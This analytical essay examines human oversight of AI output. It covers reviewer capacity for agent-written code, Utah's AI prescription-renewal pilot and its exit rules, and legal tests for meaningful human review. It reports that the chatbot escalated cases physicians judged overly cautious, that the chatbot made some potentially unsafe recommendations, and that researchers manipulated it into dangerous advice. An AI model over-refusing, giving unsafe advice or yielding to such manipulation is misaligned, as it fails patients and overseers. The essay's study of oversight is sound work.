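No engineer could read it all, because the estimated 424 hours of reading is more than the 168 hours in a week. The estimate assumes a speed of 250 words per minute, which implies about 6.4 million words. Much of this is presumably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but 250 words per minute is a speed for ordinary prose, and checking code for errors takes longer. The estimate therefore doesn't show how much time a sensible review would need.

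*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. This may not justify faster approvals, because the study, as Hochstein points out, doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs much less than an idle engineer, so some waiting may be acceptable if it allows careful review.

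Roytburg cites an ActivTrak analysis of 164,000 workers, which found that time for focused, uninterrupted work fell 9% after workers adopted AI tools, while time spent on email and messaging more than doubled. The analysis wasn't specifically about code review, but reviewing a complicated change requires this kind of uninterrupted time.

The evidence on defects is more reassuring, at least for single changes. The Anthropic researchers compared agents' code with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase, and found no difference in how often people later deleted or reverted it. However, these measures only count problems that somebody noticed, and Anthropic did not publish the raw data. Even if agents' code is as good as people's, five times as many changes will contain about five times as many errors.

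### The reviewers a team needs

The number of reviewers a team needs is

changes per day × minutes per change / (60 × review hours per reviewer per day)

Suppose a team produces 400 changes a day, and each takes 15 minutes to review properly. That is 100 hours of review a day. If each reviewer can spend five hours a day on it, the team needs 20 reviewers.

With only four reviewers, the team has 20 hours of review a day, or three minutes per change, and each reviewer handles 100 changes a day instead of 20. Four reviewers are enough for 80 changes a day, so a team can get into this position just by adopting agents that multiply its output by five, as they did at Anthropic, and not adding reviewers.

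Five hours a day is also optimistic for engineers with other duties. At Anthropic, meeting time rose 16% in a year even among technical staff who don't manage anyone. If reviewers have only three hours a day, 100 hours of work requires 34 reviewers.

Before the first review, a manager can compare the hours required with the hours available to find any shortage of review time, which the approval log won't show.

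### When there are too few reviewers

A team that can't hire enough reviewers can release fewer changes, review only the riskiest, or rely more on software. To compare some of these choices, suppose eight of the 400 daily changes contain an error that would harm users. A 15-minute review catches 60% of such errors, and a three-minute review catches 15%. Sixty of the changes affect critical systems, and these contain five of the eight errors.

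| Approach | Changes released per day | Harmful errors caught | Harmful errors released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 reviewers, 15 minutes per change | 400 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 4 reviewers, 3 minutes per change | 400 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| 4 reviewers, only 80 typical changes released | 80 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 4 reviewers, 15 minutes for the 60 critical changes and 20 others | 400 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The catch rates are invented, but fairly large changes to them would not alter the ranking of the second and fourth approaches. Skimming everything would be better only if reviewers caught more than about 39% of errors in three minutes.

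**Limiting the volume** keeps each released change as safe as it would be with 20 reviewers, but leaves 320 changes a day unreleased, including bug fixes and security updates. If agents keep producing them, the backlog grows by 320 every day, so the limit has to apply to what agents start as well as what people release. Engineers may also get around the limit by combining five changes into one, which then takes far more than 15 minutes to review. Such limits are hard to defend in a company that values speed. One Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything.

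**Sorting changes by possible damage** makes the best use of scarce reviewers. In the example, reviewers look at 20% of the changes but see about 65% of the harmful errors. Amazon's reset did this by concentrating on about 335 systems. Individual engineers do it too. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who lets auto mode handle most of his work but checks every action himself when Claude is working on live infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be.

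When changes are sorted by risk, dangerous ones labeled as routine usually get no review. If the rules put only half as many of the harmful errors in the critical group, reviewers would catch about 1.7 a day, not many more than by skimming. The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk, because one altered line in a shared component can break hundreds of services. The team also can't rely on agents to rank their own requests. An Anthropic engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. People who know the system therefore have to write the sorting rules and update them after each surprise.

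Sampling the routine changes can show whether those sorted as low-risk really are, though twenty a day is too few to catch many errors. It takes reviewers' time and patience, since most sampled changes will be clean. In the example, three of the 340 routine changes contain a harmful error. A week's sample of 100 would have only about a 59% chance of including one, and a four-week sample of 400 about 97%. The reviewer would still have to recognize the error. The sample should be random, because reviewers who choose for themselves may pick short changes or familiar authors.

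**Automating routine checks** saves reviewers from looking for problems that software can find. If this cut a proper review from 15 minutes to 10, the team would need 14 reviewers instead of 20, which is still far more than four. Someone has to build the checks, maintain them and deal with false alarms. At Anthropic, the share of interactive Claude sessions devoted to managing agents and their workflows rose from 10% to 22%. Some employees have one agent review another's output. This takes little effort, but two agents that read the same outdated wiki may make the same mistake.

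**Releasing to a few users first** limits the harm from errors that everyone missed. Amazon's own explanation of the wiki incident, that its systems let one person's error spread further than it should have, is an argument for this approach. If the March 5 fault had reached only 1% of customers for the same length of time, it would have cost about 63,000 orders instead of 6.3 million. (I am assuming that the losses would have shrunk in proportion.)

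Releasing a change to a few users first delays the full release, and faults still harm those first users. It also works badly for errors that are rare or hard to undo. If a fault affects one customer in 10,000, a trial on 10,000 customers would produce about one complaint, which is easy to overlook. Some of Amazon's incidents corrupted data that took hours to repair, and a small release can do that too. Trials are also harder when there are many changes. If a team releases 400 changes evenly over 24 hours and tries each for an hour, about 17 are on trial at any time, and it may be hard to tell which one caused a problem.

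These methods work best together. The four reviewers could fully review the 60 critical changes and sample the rest, while automated checks and gradual release cover every change. This would still let through more harmful errors than a full team of reviewers would, so it helps cope with a shortage but doesn't show that the missing 16 reviewers were unnecessary.

### Does senior sign-off help?

The sign-off requirement in Treadwell's note would have given the most experienced engineers more to review. The argument for this is that they have seen more systems fail and are more likely to recognize a dangerous change. They may also find it easier to reject one when a deadline is close. A junior engineer who has to explain a change to a senior colleague will probably try to understand it first, which is useful when an agent wrote the code.

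The objection is that the rule creates delay and shifts blame without improving detection. Suppose half of the 400 changes need senior sign-off and the team has four senior engineers. Proper reviews would take 50 hours a day, but the four have only 20 hours between them, enough for 80 changes. The other 120 wait, or the senior engineers start to skim. If they skim, the rule only changes whose name is in the approval log, and the company can blame that person when something breaks. Quinn (2026) raises both problems at Amazon in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, arguing that peer review needs the kind of people the company has been laying off and that Amazon's account of the outages blames engineers. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026.

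I think the objection is right about a blanket rule but wrong about senior review in general. A good reviewer knows the system and has time to think about the change. A mid-level engineer who has maintained the payment system for three years would probably review it better than a more senior engineer from another department. Rank is easier to write into a rule, but a list of people who know each critical system would be more useful. It would also reveal systems that only one person or nobody understands.

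A company could test this without much trouble. For a month, it could send a random half of its critical changes to a senior engineer and the other half to someone who works on the system, then compare how many real faults each kind of reviewer found and how long the changes waited. Planting errors would make the comparison faster.

The supply of knowledgeable reviewers may also shrink. In an earlier Anthropic study of its staff, some engineers worried about losing the skills to write and critique code because producing it had become so easy. The share of juniors among Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Hochstein calls the trend "unsurprising and depressing", since an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. One way to train the next reviewers is to have junior engineers review changes alongside someone who knows the system, though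 this would take more time now.

### Amazon's case against repeated approval

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register that people who repeatedly approve AI agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. He said Amazon was therefore not keen on putting a human in the loop and would do so only where absolutely necessary (Lyons (2026), in *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*).

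Brandwine's warning was about approving an agent's actions one after another, much like answering the permission prompts in Claude Code. Reviewing code is different if an engineer has 15 minutes for each of 20 changes, but with three minutes for each of 100 it is much the same, and his warning probably applies. His position is also compatible with Amazon's reset, which added reviews only for critical systems.

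*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) describes Brandwine's alternative as "accountability end to end". Every agent has its own identity, and the logs record on whose behalf it acted. If an agent writes a script that causes an outage, the person who deployed the agent is responsible. Amazon combines this with narrow permissions and automated safeguards. Hembree notes that the company has a commercial interest in removing human checkpoints, because it sells services for running large numbers of agents.

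Narrow permissions would have helped in December, when an engineer's role allowed more than it should have. Accountability is less certain to help. It gives engineers a reason to be careful about what they let an agent do, but like senior sign-off, it can shift blame without making errors easier to detect. The engineer who followed advice from an outdated wiki could have been fully accountable for the result without knowing the wiki was wrong.

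## Utah's AI prescription renewals and the decision to end full review

In January 2026, Utah let Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot, use an AI system to renew prescriptions, which the law otherwise reserves for licensed clinicians. The state had to decide when to end human review. Physicians check every renewal at first, and the plan reduces their checks in stages as cases accumulate. This is an example of an exit rule, a condition set in advance for reducing or ending full review.

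### How a renewal works

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside particular state rules so that a company can test a product for a limited time. Its agreement with Doctronic covers only renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for medicines that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out these steps:

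1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software matches the name and dose, then checks Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions, for a more recent prescription.
3. The AI asks about the condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent changes in health, including whether the patient has had the right laboratory tests.
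4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, a physician decides.
5. The renewal goes to the pharmacy, where the pharmacist can see that it came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

The patient pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

The list of about 190 medicines excludes ADHD drugs, injectables and all controlled substances, such as opioids (Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*). The state later removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the pilot also excludes drugs that require regular laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, and Nonalgorithmic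 points out that patients need blood tests to use these safely.

### The rule of 250

The agreement originally required physicians to review renewals for the first 250 patients in total. News reports in January, including one by Fortune (2026), already described a rule of 250 renewals per category of medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the per-category rule now applies. The office changed the contract so that each category advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that category and only with the office's approval.

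| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 prescriptions in a medicine group | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later cases | A sample of 5% to 10% each month |

After 250 prescriptions, the AI can send renewals without prior approval, but a physician should still review each one afterward. Doctronic seems to expect less review than that. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second phase, which would leave 900 of the 1,000 unchecked.

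The agreement lists benchmarks for the first phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but gives no numbers for them. An AI would eventually reach 250 prescriptions even if physicians rejected its recommendations 50 times, and only the office's judgment would then keep it from moving past full review.

To inform that judgment, Doctronic must report each month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with it, and what users complained about, along with a random selection of cases. It must also report any harm to a patient "of which Participant becomes aware". Doctronic may not learn of many such harms, because a patient who falls ill will probably call their own doctor. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

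Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, notes that courts have not yet worked out who is liable when medical AI causes harm (Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*). Doctronic has a malpractice policy that holds the AI to the same level of responsibility as a doctor, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Utah becomes first state to allow AI prescription refills* (2026). The state requires such insurance or self-insurance, and patients keep their right to sue. Each prescription carries a licensed physician's name, but under the original agreement the state will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber.

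### Results and criticism

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When that physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

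The 97% agreement figure is generous because a renewal counts against the AI only if both physicians object. If each physician independently spotted half of the bad renewals, only a quarter would draw objections from both. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered.

The information physicians review may be incomplete. Nonalgorithmic reports that Jaiswal and colleagues, writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, found no evidence in the public materials that the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. If a patient's kidneys are failing and the patient doesn't know, a physician who reads only the AI's interview can't know either. Even a careful physician will catch almost no errors of this kind.

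In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to patients' health records and observed that ordinary renewals often get limited individual review too. This is a fair point about the standard the AI should have to meet, but a clinic that renews a prescription in a hurry can at least open the patient's chart. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, lists improved health-record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

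The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it was live. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) pointed out that a physician still reviewed every renewal, which answers the concern about phase one but leaves later phases unaddressed. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

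In March, security researchers showed that they could manipulate the underlying chatbot into giving dangerous advice (Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026)). The state considers harm to typical users unlikely because the pilot has additional safeguards.

In October, the radio station KUER published the most informative figures, which Doctronic had reported to the state and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of the story, patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Many of the others probably ended before the AI made a recommendation, since earlier in the year it had recommended renewal in 72% of the cases it judged. Thirteen of the renewals that physicians reviewed raised safety concerns in which both physicians disagreed with the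 AI.

If those 13 were among the completed renewals, the AI made a potentially unsafe recommendation in more than 2% of them. Doctronic says publicly that there have been no adverse events, which can also be true because in phase one a physician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, the patient might have the pills before a physician could catch the mistake.

The evidence is also building up slowly. Fewer than 600 renewals have been completed, so at most two of the nine groups of medicines on the list can have reached 250. At that pace, all nine would need almost three years, about the longest the state allows a pilot to run.

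The first term ended in October 2026, but in November Nonalgorithmic described the service as still open to patients. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state. Utah has meanwhile approved three more health pilots that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

### What 250 clean cases would show

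Suppose physicians had reviewed 250 renewals and found no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a system that errs occasionally can have a lucky run. If p is the error rate and c is the physicians' catch rate, the chance of finding nothing in n independent cases is

(1 − p × c)^n

Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

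p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / c

With n = 250 and reviewers who catch every error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.2% (roughly 3/n). If the true rate were higher, the chance of finding no errors in 250 cases would be less than one in twenty. The bound rises quickly when reviewers miss errors.

| Catch rate | Highest plausible error rate after 250 clean cases | Clean cases needed to get below 1% |
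|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2% | 299 |
| 80% | 1.5% | 373 |
| 50% | 2.4% | 598 |
| 13.6% | 8.8% | 2,202 |

The last row uses the share of dangerous commands that testers rejected in Anthropic's study of coding agents. Physicians with a short interview to read should do better than that, though not necessarily well. Physicians in the patient-message experiment caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, a rate that would put the bound at roughly 4% or 5%. Nobody has published a catch rate for Doctronic's reviewers, so even if they found no errors, the error rate would remain quite uncertain.

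Errors that reviewers find also raise the bound. If reviewers catch every error, one error in 250 cases raises the bound to 1.9%, and three raise it to 3.1%.

Testing nine groups separately also makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. If the AI's error rate were 1.2% in every group, each group would have a 5% chance of a clean run, but the chance of at least one clean run among the nine would be about 37%. The state should therefore be a little suspicious of the first pass.

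### What the count leaves out

An error count gives a harmless mistake the same weight as a fatal one. If one renewal in 5,000 would seriously injure the patient, the first 250 would very probably include none, but 50,000 would include about ten. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. Reviewing a practical number of cases can't rule out errors this rare, so the state also has to test for them deliberately, for example with invented patients who have a dangerous condition.

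The first 250 patients may differ from later ones. People who try a new online service in its first months are probably more comfortable with technology and may have simpler health problems. The group for inflammation and pain also contains more than 40 medicines, from allergy tablets to prednisone, a steroid that can cause serious side effects. If patients renewed them equally often, 250 prescriptions would include only about five or six of each. But common medicines will make up most of the 250, so the group could advance with hardly any evidence on the riskier ones.

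The calculation also assumes that cases are independent, but errors often cluster. If the software's list of drug interactions is missing an entry, everyone who takes that combination gets the same wrong answer. Errors can also cluster within repeat customers, and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. The original agreement counted patients, but the revised rule counts prescriptions, so someone with three blood pressure drugs now counts three times. If every patient had two prescriptions and errors within a patient were moderately correlated (a coefficient of 0.5), 250 prescriptions would provide only as much information as about 167 independent ones. The bound with perfect reviewers would then be 1.8% instead of 1.2%.

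Finally, the count applies only to the system that produced it. The agreement provides for regular updates but doesn't restart the count after one. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians called some of its escalations overly cautious. The tuned system would approve cases that the earlier one had sent to a physician. These are probably harder than average, and the earlier count doesn't measure how well the AI handles them.

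Restarting from zero after every small change would be excessive and would discourage the company from fixing faults. It takes less work to run the new version on stored cases and have physicians review only those where its decision differs. If 20 of 600 decisions change, physicians read those 20 cases. But stored interviews can't show how patients would respond to new questions, so a change to the interview requires fresh cases. A change to the drug database or to the instructions around the model should also count as an update. Changes of this kind made Claude Code worse in 2026, even though the model itself was unchanged.

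### Silent trials and live supervision

In a silent trial, the AI works on real cases, but nobody treating the patient sees its answers. For renewals, a clinic could let the AI interview patients who have asked for a refill, while a physician decides as usual with the full chart. Researchers would then compare the two decisions. A wrong answer from the AI can't harm anyone, and the AI can't influence the physician's decision. In Utah's phase one, by contrast, the physician reviews a decision the AI has already made.

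A silent trial can also be much larger. A group of clinics that handles 3,000 renewals a month would collect more cases in one month than Doctronic completed in nine. If the AI and the physicians disagreed on 9% of them, a panel would review those 270 cases and a random sample of the agreements, in case both were wrong. Because the physicians would have the chart, the comparison could also expose errors the AI made because it lacked laboratory results.

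However, a silent trial doesn't test oversight, because it can't show whether physicians would notice the AI's errors once its answers were on their screens, or whether pharmacists would query a bad renewal. Patients also get no benefit from the AI during the trial. A silent trial makes most sense before phase one, when nobody has a good idea of the error rate.

Under live supervision, the AI system affects care while a clinician watches. In Google's clinical study of AMIE, a conversational system that interviews patients about their health, a clinician followed the conversation and could stop it. Live supervision suits a system that can do harm during a conversation, for instance by reassuring someone with chest pain who should call an ambulance.

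Live supervision is expensive because each conversation occupies a clinician, who, like a safety driver, has to stay alert while nothing goes wrong. A record without interventions also has the same statistical limit as Utah's count. If a supervisor watched 100 conversations and stopped none, up to about 3% of conversations could still require stopping, even if the supervisor never missed a problem. For prescription renewals, live supervision adds little because the main danger comes after the conversation, and a physician can read the transcript in a few minutes before the order goes out.

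### A sample exit rule

Utah's newer pilots already have stricter conditions than Doctronic's. Nolla Health's AI, which may diagnose and treat mild acne, starts with two independent physicians reviewing every prescription. To advance, it must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", the conditions under which it has to stop and escalate or turn the patient away, across hundreds of cases. A severe adverse event returns the system to full review. What this rule still lacks is a measure of how many errors the physicians miss. A fuller rule for prescription renewals could look like this:

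1. Count each group of medicines and each version of the system separately, and count each patient once. Set a minimum number of cases for the riskier medicines in the group.
2. Plant 100 errors among the cases that physicians review, using invented patients, and take the low end of the 95% interval as the catch rate. If physicians catch 85, this is 77%.
3. Keep full review until the upper bound on clinically significant errors is below 1%. With a catch rate of 77%, this takes about 390 cases with no errors found, 620 with one, or 820 with two. Stop and fix the system after a third.
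4. Allow no errors that could have killed or permanently injured a patient, even if a physician stopped them. The system must also escalate all of 300 invented cases with a known danger, such as a new pregnancy or a severe drug interaction.
5. After full review ends, have physicians check 100 randomly chosen renewals a month in each group, or all of them if there are fewer.
6. Return to full review after any serious harm, after a monthly sample with three or more significant errors, if the catch rate falls below 70%, or after a change to the system that physicians have not yet tested.

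The numbers are compromises. The third condition gives a system that fails at 390 cases two more chances to pass, so a system with a true error rate of exactly 1% would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. The monthly trigger would return such a system to full review by chance in about 4% of months. If the error rate rose to 5%, the trigger would detect the increase within a month about three-quarters of the time.

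The fifth condition sets a minimum number of cases to review because a percentage alone would give too small a sample at low volumes. Doctronic completed about 65 renewals a month, so a sample of 5% to 10% would be three to seven cases a month across all nine groups. If 2% of renewals contained errors, a 10% sample would include one only about once every eight months.

Doctronic's AI would not pass, because physicians found 13 safety concerns in fewer than 600 renewals. That is an error rate above 2%, without counting any they missed.

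The 1% limit should depend on how often doctors make mistakes when they renew prescriptions themselves. It may be too strict if busy doctors make mistakes more often than that, and a silent trial would be a good way to find out. Pavelle also argues that delays in getting prescriptions lead to deaths, because people go without their medicines. But patients also get their renewals under full review, so keeping it mainly takes physicians' time. Reviewing 600 renewals at five minutes each takes 50 hours, spread over nine months.

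The time physicians spend on review matters more to the company. A $4 fee doesn't cover five minutes of work by a physician who costs more than $48 an hour, so Doctronic probably can't make money on renewals until full review ends. That is a good reason for someone other than Doctronic to decide when to end it. If the service grows, full review will become expensive, but the cases needed to justify ending it will also accumulate much faster.

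## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

Utah wrote its conditions for human review into a contract with one company, but most organizations that start using an AI system have only general laws to follow. Data protection laws in the EU, the UK and California restrict the use of software to make important decisions about people without meaningful human involvement. The EU's AI Act also requires people to oversee high-risk systems. These laws mainly concern whether reviewers have the authority, training and information to change a decision. None of them requires an organization to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

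### Why a token reviewer doesn't count

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as an automatic loan refusal. An organization may still make such decisions if it needs them for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

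The EU's data protection authorities said in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) that a company can't avoid Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by having an employee click "confirm" at the end. The reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision", and employees who rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles don't count, according to IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, adds that the review should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has supplied.

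If an employee only passes on the software's answer, nobody has considered the affected person's case, and the outcome is the same as it would be without the employee. Authority and competence roughly match causal power and epistemic access, two of the four conditions for an effective reviewer. The test omits the other two, self-control and fitting intentions, so a capable reviewer who has stopped paying attention could still formally pass it.

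### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a decision split between two organizations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan, and banks use its scores to decide on applications. A person who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of their score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and did not disclose how it weighted each factor. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

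The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, applicants could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have owed them one and the bank did not know how the score was calculated.

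Under this judgment, what the person at the end may do matters less than what usually happens. A bank clerk may have full authority to approve a loan despite a low score, but that authority means little if nobody uses it. The same reasoning could plausibly apply within a single organization. The EDPS describes a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to estimate the risk that a suspect would reoffend. Officers had the final say, but they frequently followed the tool. Where people rely on a system this heavily, the EDPS recommends a presumption of automation, meaning that the organization should treat the system as if it were operating on its own. (The EDPS offers this as practical advice and not as an interpretation of the law.)

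Whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score is a sensible test of who owes the applicant an explanation, but a poor test of whether a person reviewed the score carefully. A careful clerk who received accurate scores would also follow them nearly every time.

### Uber's risk team

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at what reviewers had done in an April 2023 ruling on four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* sets out Uber's account of the process:

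1. Software searched for signs of fraud using dozens of rules.
2. Two members of Uber's risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyze other facts as well as the software's information.
3. Uber told the driver that the deactivation was final.

Uber's review process was quite thorough on paper, with two reviewers and a written procedure, and a lower court accepted in 2021 that people made these decisions. But the appeal court found that three of the four deactivations were solely automated. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them respond. The messages to these drivers did not specify what they had done wrong.

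WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber failed to show that the work of the risk team in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team based its decision on a conversation with the blocked driver. However, Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before deactivating the account, which was enough to make real human intervention plausible.

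The ruling is valuable because the court did not accept a description of the procedure as proof that it worked. But the court's standard was fairly easy to meet. An interview gives the reviewer information that the software lacks, such as an innocent reason for an odd pattern of trips, yet a team could interview every driver and still uphold most of the false accusations.

Uber later incurred €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two drivers the information the appeal court had ordered, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by the drivers' union ADCU. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that no human intervened when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or deactivated them for low ratings.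 Uber will appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. Because this case was about the absence of human review, we learn less from it than from the 2023 ruling about how much review is enough.

Companies also have an incentive to claim that a person decides, because the Amsterdam court held that the GDPR's right to information about a decision's logic covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person decides, and prefers the broader reading that Austria's regulator adopted in 2020. Under the narrow reading, a person whose case goes to an ineffective reviewer can lose the right to an explanation and get almost no benefit from the review. Article 86 of the final AI Act partly fills this gap by giving people a right to an explanation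 of some decisions based on high-risk systems.

### Provider and deployer duties under the AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the people assigned to oversight to:

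- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The provider can build human oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by matching faces on camera, two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for uses such as policing and border control.

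Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities.

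The AI Act is one of the few laws to name a psychological tendency, automation bias. But it only requires providers to enable reviewers to stay aware of this bias, and a warning in the manual might be enough. Awareness is probably a weak remedy, since flawed advice misled physicians in a randomized trial even after they had 20 hours of AI training. Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", which arguably means that the design has to work for real reviewers. A provider could best show this by testing whether reviewers detect errors. The Act doesn't specify such a test, though it does require providers to declare the system's accuracy.

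These duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Many systems already on the market by then will have a grace period unless their design changes significantly.

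Detailed instructions are scarce. The European Commission's recent draft guidelines cover transparency and the classification of high-risk systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on the design requirements, which include Article 14. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU formally recognizes such a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says exactly how to give a person the required competence, training and authority.

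### The UK statute and its regulator

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations on whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case, so they could accept a weak form of review or rule one out.

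The Act also relaxed the rules on automated decisions from February 5, 2026, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Organizations were previously banned from automating significant decisions, with some exceptions. They can now automate most of these decisions if they inform people and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health.

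The same Act sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services. A decision counts as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would apparently fall outside this definition if an officer could have intervened, even if the officer never looked at it.

The country's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is more demanding about ordinary organizations. According to the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a human should:

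- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors

The human should do this for every decision, rather than in spot checks, and before the decision takes effect. The organization should record how the human was involved.

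The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers the ICO contacted thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. In one example, software rated candidates red, amber or green and also showed the manager their answers. The manager was trained to review everyone but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though other candidates in the same process may have had a proper review.

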